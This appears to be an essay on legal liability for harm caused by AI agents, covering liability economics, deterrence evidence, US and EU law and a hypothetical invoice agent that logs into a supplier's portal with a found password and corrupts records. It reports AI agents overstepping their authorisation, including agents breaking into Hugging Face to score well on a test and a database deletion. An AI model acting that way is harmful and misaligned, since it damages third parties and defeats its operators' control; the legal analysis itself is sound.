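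This matters for Sacks and Huang's argument because holding back a system is a decision about activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts rarely examine such decisions in negligence cases. He writes that if he hit someone with his SUV, a court would ask whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. He thinks courts would examine an AI developer's precautions but not its decision to train and release a poorly understood system. If he is right, a developer that takes the usual precautions faces little risk of negligence liability, and only strict liability would give it a legal reason to hold a system back.

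Weil wants courts to hold developers of the most advanced AI strictly liable, as they already hold people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. But courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that they should drop the requirement that an activity be uncommon. The activity-level argument supports him, since a risk that remains after reasonable care causes more total harm when a million companies impose it than when ten do. It would be odd if outsiders lost the protection of strict liability just as AI agents became common.

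Strict liability has a disadvantage when victims can also prevent harm. A supplier that expects full compensation has less reason to protect its customer portal with strong passwords. The usual solution is a defence of contributory negligence, which prevents a careless victim from recovering damages. This gives the victim a reason to take care again, but not to limit its activity. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the two sides' levels of care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. Hardly anybody wants suppliers to close their portals for fear of harm from AI agents, which favours strict liability for operators.

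### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Several parties may be able to prevent the same accident. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi suggested looking for the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. If the freight company can prevent the accident for $12,000 and the other firms would have to spend $50,000 to do so, the freight company should pay for the damage, because it will then take the $12,000 precaution.

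The operator can prevent many AI accidents at a lower cost than anyone else. A company can remove a stray password from its agent's machine in a few minutes, while the developer doesn't know that the password exists. The operator may also be the only one who knows that a particular database has no backup.

The developer is better placed to reduce a risk when one change to the model would help everyone who uses it. Suppose a thousand companies face the same risk as the freight company, and approval steps would cost them $12 million a year in total. If the developer could achieve the same reduction in risk by retraining the model for $3 million a year, it would be wasteful to have a thousand employees approving bulk changes. Making a model resistant to prompt injection is often a change of this kind.

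Sometimes the cheapest cost avoider is neither the operator nor the developer. In the PocketOS case it was arguably Railway, which later changed how it handled deletions and so protected its customers from carelessness by both agents and people. A rule that covers only the operator and the developer would have left Railway out.

Shavell warns that Calabresi's idea depends on either party being able to prevent the accident alone. Often each can reduce the risk but not remove it. The best plan may then require both to take precautions. For example, the developer could train the model to respect boundaries while the operator restricts its access. Putting the whole loss on the party that can avoid the accident most cheaply would leave the other with too little reason to help.

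Feldman and Kim show that a court can excuse an injurer who should have taken care, even in a simple case. In their example, a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 loss gives an expected loss of $100. The injurer can remove the risk for $60, and the victim can halve it for $40. The total cost is lowest if the injurer spends $60 and the victim spends nothing. But if the victim has already spent $40, only $50 of expected loss remains, so a court that takes the victim's behaviour as given will excuse the injurer from spending $60 to remove it. The total cost is then $90 instead of $60.

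A developer might benefit from the same mistake. If operators had already taken some precautions, each extra improvement to the model would look less valuable, and a court could excuse the developer from making an improvement that would have been the cheaper option from the start. A court can avoid this by asking what each party should have done if the other had also acted sensibly. But it would need to know the cost and effect of everyone's precautions, which is hard when the parties themselves are unsure.

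Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, proposed that courts answer an easier question, namely which party is better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison. The operator is nearly always better placed to do this for an agent's passwords and permissions, but the developer probably is for a tendency that appears only across thousands of customers' logs.

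### Where bargaining works and where it fails

The law doesn't have to find the cheapest cost avoider if the parties can bargain. Suppose the law makes only operators liable, but the developer can fix the problem for $3 million. Each of the thousand companies would pay up to $12,000 more for the improved model, because it could then drop its approval step without increasing the risk. If the developer charged each of them $5,000, it would collect $5 million and make a $2 million profit, and the companies would gain too. The developer could also promise to cover losses caused by the model, which would give it a direct reason to fix the problem.

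This works only if customers can tell which model is safer. Shavell describes restaurant-goers who know how common food poisoning is in general but can't tell which restaurants are clean. A restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so no restaurant has a reason to spend more. Independent tests of AI models only partly solve this problem, because their results vary so much between settings.

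According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay critical of expanding liability, software companies usually sell their products "as-is", disclaim all liability in long contracts, and give consumers almost no power to negotiate. Such terms may still be efficient, since a well-informed customer could accept the risk in return for a lower price. A large bank may be able to judge whether that trade is worthwhile, but the wholesaler probably can't and may not have read the contract.

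Bargaining works much less well for outsiders. Hyperdimensional raises the case of a prompt injection that leads an AI system to cause a loss to an uninvolved third party. In theory, the firms that share the booking database could pay the freight company to adopt its approval step, since it would save them $15,000 and cost the company $12,000. But if there are 1,500 of them, each would gain only $10 a year on average. No firm will negotiate over $10, and each would prefer to let the others pay. A supplier whose portal an agent might break into next year has even less chance of reaching a deal, because it doesn't know which operator to approach.

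Outsiders therefore need a legal right to compensation that is in place before an accident happens. The operator and developer can still agree on who ultimately bears the cost.

### Evidence from other fields

Most of this is theory, and the evidence for it is weaker than many supporters of liability assume. In *Does Tort Deter?*, van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) examined reviews of research on several areas of liability and found clear evidence of deterrence in only one, the liability of company directors to their shareholders. For the other areas, including medicine, road accidents and defective products, they concluded that the evidence doesn't establish whether liability deters harm. Most of the studies examined what happened when lawmakers reduced liability, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if lawmakers increased it.

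In the early 1970s, 16 American states adopted no-fault motor insurance, in which injured people claim from their own insurers and have a limited right to sue the driver who hit them. If liability makes drivers careful, fatal accidents should have increased. Van Rooij and Brownlee cover studies of this effect, including some from other countries. Six found increases of 2 to 15 percent, and five found no effect.

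In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) estimated that no-fault rules, which reduce drivers' liability for accidents, increased traffic deaths by about 6 percent. They used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia between 1970 and 1998. States had usually introduced no-fault rules together with compulsory insurance, and they separated the two effects, which earlier studies had not tried to do. They found that insurance itself also led to more deaths, as one would expect if drivers take less care when an insurer will pay.

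These studies seem best explained by a small deterrent effect. If the true effect were zero, about as many studies should have found fewer deaths as found more, but hardly any found fewer. The effect might be larger for AI operators. A driver who causes a crash may die in it, so drivers have a strong reason to be careful even without liability. An operator whose agent corrupts other firms' records may suffer no harm unless the law makes it pay for the damage.

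In medicine, researchers usually look at whether care gets worse when a state caps the damages that patients can win. Van Rooij and Brownlee cite a systematic review of eight studies of caps on damages for losses such as pain and suffering, and report that six found no link with the quality of care. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, which used American hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys, estimated that liability plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. But *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black 2022), published after van Rooij and Brownlee's survey, found that caps were associated with more preventable harm to hospital patients. That is a good reason not to treat the findings of little or no effect as settled.

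The effect is probably weak partly because doctors seldom pay for their mistakes. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that only 2 to 3 percent of patients injured by negligence file a claim, and only half of those receive money. If the freight company faced similar odds, its approval step would reduce its expected damages by at most $225 a year, so the company would not spend $12,000 on the step. Many victims of AI agents may be just as unlikely to file a claim, like the organisations that never noticed Anthropic's models breaking in.

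Larger awards could make up for rare claims. If one victim in three collects, tripling the damages restores the full expected payment. In a laboratory game that van Rooij and Brownlee describe, damages equal to the harm kept students cooperating only when the chance of having to pay was high enough. When the chance was lower, cooperation required triple damages. A game among students is weak evidence about how companies behave, but the result fits the theory.

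Company directors face better-informed opponents: shareholders, who know who the directors are and have a lot of money at stake. Seven studies found that directors took more risks when insurance protected them from shareholders' lawsuits. One of them found that insured directors were more likely to overpay when buying other companies. Some of this may be because reckless directors buy more insurance, but the studies are still the best evidence that liability affects business decisions. A large company that runs agents for corporate customers, keeps good logs and has a legal department is in a similar position to these directors. It is likely to respond to liability much more than a small firm whose agent does damage that nobody traces.

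An insurer that has to pay for accidents could in principle inspect its customers and insist on precautions. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that insurers of company directors charged riskier companies more but did not monitor those companies' conduct. Insurers of AI agents may do better, but they would need to know which precautions work.

Liability can also produce precautions that help defend a lawsuit but don't make anyone safer. Frakes and Gruber studied the American military health system, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals can't sue for negligence, although their dependents can. They used the closure of base hospitals, which forced patients to seek care elsewhere, to estimate the effect of immunity. Immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 percent with no measurable harm to patients, a result they call "suggestive". The equivalent for an AI operator would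 be an approval step that the company keeps only to show a court, with an employee who approves every request without checking it.

Critics of liability worry most about lost innovation. Hyperdimensional points out that rocket launches, covid vaccines and internet platforms all had some protection from lawsuits, and warns that liability could bring the software industry's growth to "a dramatic halt". These examples show that protected industries can innovate, but not that they would have failed without protection. An older review that van Rooij and Brownlee cite found the evidence on product liability and innovation inconclusive. In medicine, one review found that caps on damages were associated with a larger supply of doctors, while another found mixed results.

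Strict liability will sometimes make a company abandon a system worth running, because the company pays for all the harm but usually collects only part of the benefit. Customers get more from a useful product than they pay for it, and competitors copy the idea. Weil argues that strict liability would slow AI down only where the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is where society should want caution, but this assumes that companies collect all the benefits of what they build. Under strict liability, the freight company would reject an agent that earns it $15,000 and costs it $17,000, even if the agent also saved customers $4,000 worth of delays at no charge and so did more good than harm.

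## Who is liable under present law when an AI agent causes harm

The freight company adopted its approval step because it expected to pay for any damage. Whether an operator should expect to pay depends on the law. Dickinson Wright points out that Congress has passed no statute on liability for AI agents. An American victim has to fit a claim into older rules about careless people, faulty products, employees and human hackers.

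The invoice agent is a useful test of those rules. Suppose the wholesaler and its supplier are both in California. The agent entered the supplier's portal unasked, using the password from the old email, and corrupted the records of a dozen other customers. The supplier spent $60,000 restoring the records and wants the wholesaler to pay.

The supplier may have an easy claim for breach of contract, because the two companies already do business. If the portal's terms forbid automated logins, the supplier has to prove only the terms, the breach and the loss. It might win even if the agent clicked "I agree", because nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can commit a company to a contract that no human reviewed. But the dozen customers have no contract with the wholesaler, and most people whose systems an agent might enter have none with its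 operator. They have to rely mainly on tort law, which lets people claim for harm without a contract.

### Negligence

A negligence claim is about the wholesaler's own conduct. Causation under California law requires that the wholesaler's carelessness actually caused the damage and that the damage was a foreseeable result, according to a legislative analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025).

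The supplier can argue that a sensible company would have deleted old passwords from the mailbox or blocked logins to outside websites, and that either precaution would have prevented the damage. Carelessness is therefore easier to prove against the operator than against the developer, whose mistake would be hard to find in months of training.

The hardest question is what a sensible company would do with an AI agent, because there is little settled practice to compare the wholesaler's conduct with. A survey of the law published by Mondaq predicts that courts will look at how a company chose its vendor, tested the agent, supervised it and responded to problems. It also predicts that the standard will change quickly, so running an agent with little oversight could seem reasonable today and negligent in a few years. For now, the wholesaler can argue that, like everyone else, it used the vendor's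 recommended settings.

The claim could also fail because American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial harm. The supplier would therefore want the court to treat its corrupted records as damaged property. That would be harder to argue if the agent had only copied confidential prices.

Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, thought even Hugging Face might have trouble proving negligence. Hugging Face's best argument would be that OpenAI shouldn't have relaxed its models' safeguards, but OpenAI had good reasons to test the models without them. Weil wrote this in July, before OpenAI published its account of the earlier warnings. A claim that OpenAI should have stopped the test after the June alert looks much stronger.

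### Product liability and consumer protection

The wholesaler didn't make the agent, so the supplier would normally bring a product-liability claim against the developer or the company that sold the application. The supplier would have to prove that a defect or a missing warning caused the damage.

Product liability in America is only partly strict. Since 1998, an influential restatement of the law for judges has recommended a "risk-utility" test for design defects, which Hyperdimensional describes as closer to negligence. An agent's tendency to use any password it finds is a matter of design, since every copy of the model has it. The supplier would therefore probably need to show that a safer design was feasible, such as one that asks a person before logging in anywhere new.

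A failure-to-warn claim would allege that the vendor never told the wholesaler how agents get around obstacles. A clear warning would help the vendor's defence but hurt the wholesaler's, because the wholesaler would have run the agent despite knowing the danger.

A product-liability claim also requires the court to accept that software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed product-liability claims against a chatbot company to proceed in 2025. That case concerned a teenager's death, and a court may be less willing to extend the law when the harm is a company's corrupted records.

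Consumer-protection law can apply even if nobody intended a break-in. The FTC and state attorneys general can act against a company that deceives people about how safe its AI is, or whose practices are unfair. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by other benefits. The supplier can't bring an FTC case itself. It would have to persuade officials to take up the case, and their order might change the wholesaler's behaviour without making it pay for the damage.

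Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly on these grounds. According to Dickinson Wright, the state wants a court to stop OpenAI from advertising ChatGPT as safe and from developing new models without guardrails that a third party has approved. No court has ruled on this yet. If Florida won, a judge would impose something very like a licensing rule, which makes the case a strange one for people who prefer liability to regulation.

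### Anti-hacking law and intent

If the wholesaler's bookkeeper had broken into the portal herself, the obvious law to use would be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. Victims can sue under it, and prosecutors can bring charges. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says a claimant like the supplier has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, thereby obtained information from a "protected" computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

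Nearly any computer connected to the internet is protected. Under the U.S. Code, loss includes the cost of investigating and restoring data, so $60,000 is well above the minimum. Whether the agent had authorisation is less clear. If the supplier had issued the password to the wholesaler, the login itself may have been allowed. The supplier would then have to argue that the agent exceeded that permission when it altered other customers' records.

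Intent is the main obstacle. One part of the Act covers anyone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and as a result causes damage and loss, even if the damage is accidental. Nobody at the wholesaler meant to enter the portal. The Act also rules out claims for negligent design of software, so the supplier can't get around the intent requirement by accusing a software company of carelessness. Common Dreams published an opinion piece calling the excuse "we had no idea" a potential loophole and urging prosecutors to test it in court.

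An operator that has seen its agents break into systems before has a weaker excuse, but knowing about a risk isn't the same as intending the result. Keith reports that the panellists noted that some criminal statutes cover recklessness. The CFAA mentions recklessness only in connection with the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the entry was intentional.

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the most important American ruling on AI agents and anti-hacking law so far. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents off Amazon's site, then sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, but temporary stays during the appeal kept the order from taking effect, as Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) recounts. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court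 for the western states, cancelled the order and sent the case back to the district court.

The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, the browser runs on the user's own computer. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back directions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes them as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They also worried that Amazon's interpretation of the law could make criminals of ordinary people who use agents.

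The ruling seems to support the view that whoever runs an agent is responsible for what it does. In the invoice case, the same reasoning would probably make the wholesaler the party that entered the portal. But Comet's users had asked the Assistant to go to Amazon, so the court didn't have to decide how the law treats an agent that goes somewhere its user never mentioned. One of the judges, John Hinderaker, had raised the problem at the hearing when he asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a wire report carried by Stockopedia. The law firm ZwillGen takes the ruling to mean that an agent can't intentionally access a computer, since it isn't a person. If so, the intent has to come from a human, and in the invoice case no human intended the access.

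The technical details also limit the ruling, because many agents run on a provider's servers, which connect to outside websites directly. Another judge, Eric Tung, suggested at the hearing that a user might be handing Perplexity a key that it then uses to enter Amazon's computers. That comparison would fit a server-based agent better than it fits Comet. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, says in McCarthy's article that providers that do too much for their users will cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become responsible themselves.

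A lawsuit against OpenAI may force a court to address intent. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued the company under California's unfair-competition and anti-hacking laws. The Ninth Circuit has noted that the anti-hacking law covers a person who accesses a computer or causes the access. OpenAI, which is contesting the suit, was running its own agents, so it has no outside user to blame. It can still argue that nobody there knew about the break-ins, since these laws generally require knowing or intentional conduct.

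### Why a break-in may leave nobody liable

Weil warns that the law may let a company escape responsibility for a break-in because an AI agent, rather than an employee, carried it out. Under the rule of *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have had to pay for the damage even if it had hired, trained and supervised the employee perfectly. An AI agent has no legal duties, so it can't commit a wrong that would make the company liable under this rule.

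In the invoice case, if the bookkeeper had broken into the portal herself, she might have committed a crime, and the wholesaler would probably have to pay for the damage. If the agent breaks in, nobody has committed a crime, because nobody intended the entry, and the wholesaler is not negligent if it took reasonable care. Without a contract, the supplier could bear the whole $60,000 loss.

The gap is limited because a careless operator is still liable for negligence, and the operators in the best-documented incidents had missed ordinary precautions. Victims go uncompensated for harm that occurs despite reasonable care and for harm from carelessness they can't prove. That could still distort companies' choices. Suppose a bookkeeper and an agent do the same job at the same cost, and each causes $5,000 of expected harm a year to outsiders despite good supervision. The company pays for the harm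 the bookkeeper causes but not for the harm the agent causes, so the agent is $5,000 a year cheaper only because outsiders bear the loss.

Some lawyers think existing law can close the gap in liability. The law firm Dickinson Wright notes that the American restatement of agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, and concludes that a company can't claim its software acted on its own. This argument works well when a company's liability doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, as with a purchase that its agent makes. It works less well for a break-in, because calling the agent a tool identifies the defendant but doesn't show that the defendant did anything wrong. Similarly, if someone's hammer slips and breaks a neighbour's window, the neighbour still has to prove carelessness or intent to recover money from the owner.

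A court might instead borrow the ordinary rules on agents and principals (the people agents act for), which Mondaq's survey describes. A principal is bound by what it authorised, expressly or through its past conduct, and by what it led outsiders to believe it had authorised. An instruction to "clear the backlog" probably doesn't authorise the agent to log in to another company's website. But a principal can adopt an unauthorised act afterwards by knowingly accepting its benefits. If the bookkeeper found out how the agent had got the order number and used the number anyway, the supplier could argue that the wholesaler had approved the login.

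Daniel Gervais and John Nay want courts to go further and attribute an AI agent's conduct to a person or company after considering, among other things, how far the agent went beyond its instructions and whether it kept pushing past obstacles. No court has adopted this test. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises their argument that courts already infer intent from behaviour and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. The comparison with corporations is helpful but incomplete, because when a court attributes knowledge to a corporation, some employee usually had that knowledge, and nobody at the wholesaler did.

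Even treating agents like employees would leave some victims without compensation. Weil compares a nightclub bouncer who handles a customer too roughly with one who leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The club pays for the customer's broken arm but not for the rival's injuries. Weil thinks the Hugging Face attack resembles the first case, since the agents were trying to score well on the test OpenAI had set them. The invoice agent's login was also part of its job. But an agent that pursued its own goal, picked up in training, would resemble the second case, and its victims might get nothing, although people fear this kind of failure most. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill to extend liability for agents' hacking, and Trahan's draft would extend it for harm in general.

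### Decisions about chatbots, summaries and hiring

Courts have been quicker to hold companies responsible for what their AI says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer relied on the airline's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own answers. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay. It reasoned that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. The decision is final, but it doesn't bind other courts, and the sum was less than a thousand dollars.

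A German court reached a similar result against Google, a much bigger company. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams, and on 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google argued users could check the answers themselves. The judges rejected this argument. They also refused to apply the limited liability that German courts give to ordinary search engines, because the summaries made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages rather than listing what other people had written. The Indian Express' *Why a new court ruling against Google’s AI Overviews* quotes the judges as calling these claims "unique assertions invented by Google's AI tool". The ruling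 is preliminary, and Google stressed in June that it was not yet final.

*Mobley v. Workday* suggests that AI vendors, and not only the customers who use their products, can sometimes be liable for the results. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software, which employers use to screen job applications, discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal court in California let his case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' "agent", which would make it subject to the same discrimination laws. In 2025 the court provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated. The "agent" in the case is Workday, not its software, so the decision doesn't make AI agents into agents in the legal sense.

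These cases make it very unlikely that a company can escape liability by blaming its chatbot. They are weaker evidence about a break-in, because the AI in them was doing its assigned job, even if badly, as when Air Canada's chatbot answered questions about fares. The wholesaler did not deploy its invoice agent to enter a supplier's portal, and a court would still have to find some rule that the wholesaler had broken.

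### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. AB 316, the bill that added this section, passed its final votes in both chambers without opposition.

The legislative analysis of AB 316 calls the bill "largely preemptive", because no defendant had yet tested the autonomy defence in court. Companies accused of causing harm through AI had used other arguments, such as free speech or a failure to prove negligence. AB 316 doesn't affect those arguments. The bill also doesn't create strict liability, as the law firm Baker Botts explains, so the supplier, as plaintiff, must still prove that the agent caused the damage and that the damage was foreseeable. A defendant may also argue that somebody else was partly at fault.

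Courts could find it hard to separate the banned argument from the permitted ones. The wholesaler can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen that an invoice program would break into a supplier's portal. Both arguments rely on the agent having done something unexpected. A judge who accepted the second too easily would restore most of the defense that the legislature eliminated.

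Foreseeability, however, usually concerns the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. The supplier would need to show that a company could expect an agent to misuse a password left within its reach, even if the company could not have predicted this particular login. Each published incident makes this easier to show. After PocketOS lost its database in April through a token left in an unrelated file, it is difficult to call a similar accident unforeseeable. If an agent fails in a completely new way, its operator will have a better defence, so the victims will have a weaker claim.

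### European law

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems, which it calls "deployers", to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it is dangerous, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

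These duties might not help the supplier. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, but probably not matching invoices. The EU has postponed most of these duties until December 2027. Once they apply, regulators can fine a deployer that ignores them, but the Act gives victims no right to damages. A victim would have to sue under national law and use the breach as evidence of carelessness.

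The revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim for harm caused by defective products, including software and AI, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. They have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless. The claim is mainly against the manufacturer, which for an AI agent means the developer or the company that sells the application. An operator counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product.

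The directive also makes a claim easier to prove. Once an injured person has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it may be enough to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the manufacturer then has to disprove it. This greatly helps claimants when nobody can trace a model's behaviour to a faulty line of code.

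But the directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| What an AI agent's defect causes | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient is injured because an agent altered a hospital's records | Yes |
| Somebody suffers a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's private photographs | Yes |
| An agent corrupts a supplier's customer records | No, because the supplier uses them professionally |
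| A shop loses a week's sales | No, because the loss is purely financial |

A European supplier in the invoice case would therefore receive no compensation under the new rules. The rules also would not cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack, where the victim was a company and OpenAI was running an internal test of a model it had never put on the market.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to fill part of this gap. It covered fault-based claims, including those against operators, and would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, once a victim had proved that the operator was careless, the court would also have presumed that the carelessness led to what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.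 Victims of careless operators are left with national laws, which differ from country to country.

The incidents of 2026 reopened the argument. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, Axel Voss and Kim van Sparrentak, now see gaps in the law. They argue that it doesn't fully protect people and businesses when large AI companies run experiments that harm them. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's work on technology, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. In August, the Commission gained powers to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models, and it has since asked some of them for information about their safety practices.

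Virkkunen and her critics are partly addressing different problems. The Commission can demand information from developers and fine them, which may prevent some accidents. But the money from a fine doesn't go to a company that spent a month repairing the damage done by somebody else's agent. Even if the Act works as well as Virkkunen expects, that company will still need a way to claim compensation.

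### What "solely responsible" means

Dickinson Wright describes provider's terms that make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Under those terms, a wholesaler that pays the supplier $60,000 probably can't recover any of the money from the provider, even if the main cause was the model's tendency to work around obstacles.

The clause doesn't stop the supplier, which never signed it, from suing the provider. Mondaq's survey says that such terms don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely when a company that designed or controlled the agent tries to disclaim responsibility. In the EU, a manufacturer can't use a contract to avoid its liability to an injured person under the new directive.

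However, a provider that loses to the supplier may be able to recover the money from another company. Contracts between companies often contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses. If the wholesaler had given the provider an indemnity, the provider could pay the supplier and then demand the $60,000 from the wholesaler. The supplier would be no worse off, but the provider would have less reason to fix the model.

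Customers can ask for the opposite terms. The survey suggests that a business should seek an indemnity for harm from an agent's unauthorised conduct, and warns that vendors may insist on human oversight in return. If the wholesaler accepted that condition and then let the agent run unattended to save time, it could lose the indemnity. A bank can hire lawyers to negotiate these terms, but the wholesaler will most likely accept the provider's standard terms, which will determine how the loss is shared.

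### Proving what happened

A victim must first find out whose agent caused the harm. In the invoice case this is simple, because the agent used the wholesaler's login. It was much harder for Hugging Face. Weil notes that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model behind them, and learned which it was only when OpenAI came forward. Companies can also make their agents harder to recognise. Part of Amazon's complaint was that Comet didn't send a label identifying it as an agent.

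The supplier's records will show a login and some damaged files. The wholesaler holds the evidence of carelessness, including the agent's instructions and permissions and any record that someone had noticed similar behaviour before. American courts let each side demand documents from the other, but usually only after the claimant has described a plausible case, which can be the hardest part for a victim with few facts. In much of Europe, claimants have traditionally had weaker rights to the other side's documents, so the disclosure orders in the new directive matter more there.

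An AI agent's logs might be used as evidence against its operator, but a court can't order a company to hand over logs that never existed. A careless operator therefore gains from keeping none, because that makes a claim harder to prove. A careful operator still has good reason to keep logs, since they can show that an employee checked a request properly. Courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but that does little about records the company never kept. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be too short. Anthropic took about three months to find its first break-in, although it had the logs and knew what to look for.

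Proof gets even harder when several companies' agents share a job. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes systems in which one agent splits up a task and passes the parts to specialist agents from other companies. Suppose the wholesaler's agent asks a second company's agent to match the bill, and that agent asks a third company's agent to search for the order number. The wholesaler may not know that the other two companies were involved. American law has a doctrine for products assembled from several makers' parts, but it assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance, whereas here software chose the agents while the job was running.

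Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the companies loses the autonomy defence. That seems too pessimistic, since the law bars the defence for every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. The bigger problem is that each company can still blame the other two. If the records show only that one of the three agents corrupted the data, and each is equally likely to have done it, the probability that any particular company's agent was responsible is one in three. Civil claims normally require a probability above one in two, so the supplier could lose against all three companies.

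Courts have sometimes helped victims who couldn't prove which defendant harmed them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who was hit in the eye and couldn't prove whose shot it was. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he hadn't caused the injury. But both hunters had been careless and both were in court, whereas the supplier would first have to show that all three companies were careless, which is difficult without knowing what each agent did.

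Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require records that trace requests from one company's agent to another's. Until such records exist, the supplier's best option may be to ignore the chain of requests and sue the wholesaler for letting its agent pass on work and passwords without restriction. The supplier would then have to prove only that the wholesaler could have disabled this ability and that doing so would have kept the password from the other agents.

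## Harms too large for an operator to pay for

The supplier has a reason to sue because the wholesaler can pay $60,000. But an AI agent could do far more damage than the company running it could pay for.

Suppose a company with $5 million in assets maintains software that thousands of hospitals and banks have built into their own systems, and the company uses an AI agent to write and publish updates. Each year, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent publishes an update that shuts those systems down and causes $10 billion of harm. The probability is made up, but a loss of that size is plausible. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, cites estimates that the outage cost the United States tens of billions of dollars.

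### The judgment-proof problem

The expected loss to society is $10 billion divided by 10,000, or $1 million a year. The company can lose at most its $5 million, so its own expected loss is $500 a year. For $100,000 a year, it could have an engineer test every update on a separate system, which would halve the risk. This would save society $500,000 a year but the company only $250, so a company that cares only about profit won't pay for the testing.

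Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company ignores the part of any liability that exceeds its assets. If *A* is its assets, *L* is the larger loss it might cause, and *p*(*x*) is the probability of that loss when it spends *x* on care, it chooses the *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*A* instead of *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. Under strict liability, the less it owns, the less care it takes, and a company with very few assets takes none.

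Such a company also takes on too many risky activities. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm. In the software example, the agent is worth running only if it brings in more than $600,000 a year, which is the cost of the testing plus the expected harm that remains. But the company will run it without testing if it brings in more than $500.

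The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, because a company that takes reasonable care isn't liable. Under strict liability, the software company would need $2 billion in assets before the testing paid for itself. Under negligence, it would need $1 billion, if courts made it pay for every accident that happened without testing. The testing easily passes the Hand test, so a court would surely find the company negligent for skipping it, but victims still couldn't collect money the company doesn't have.

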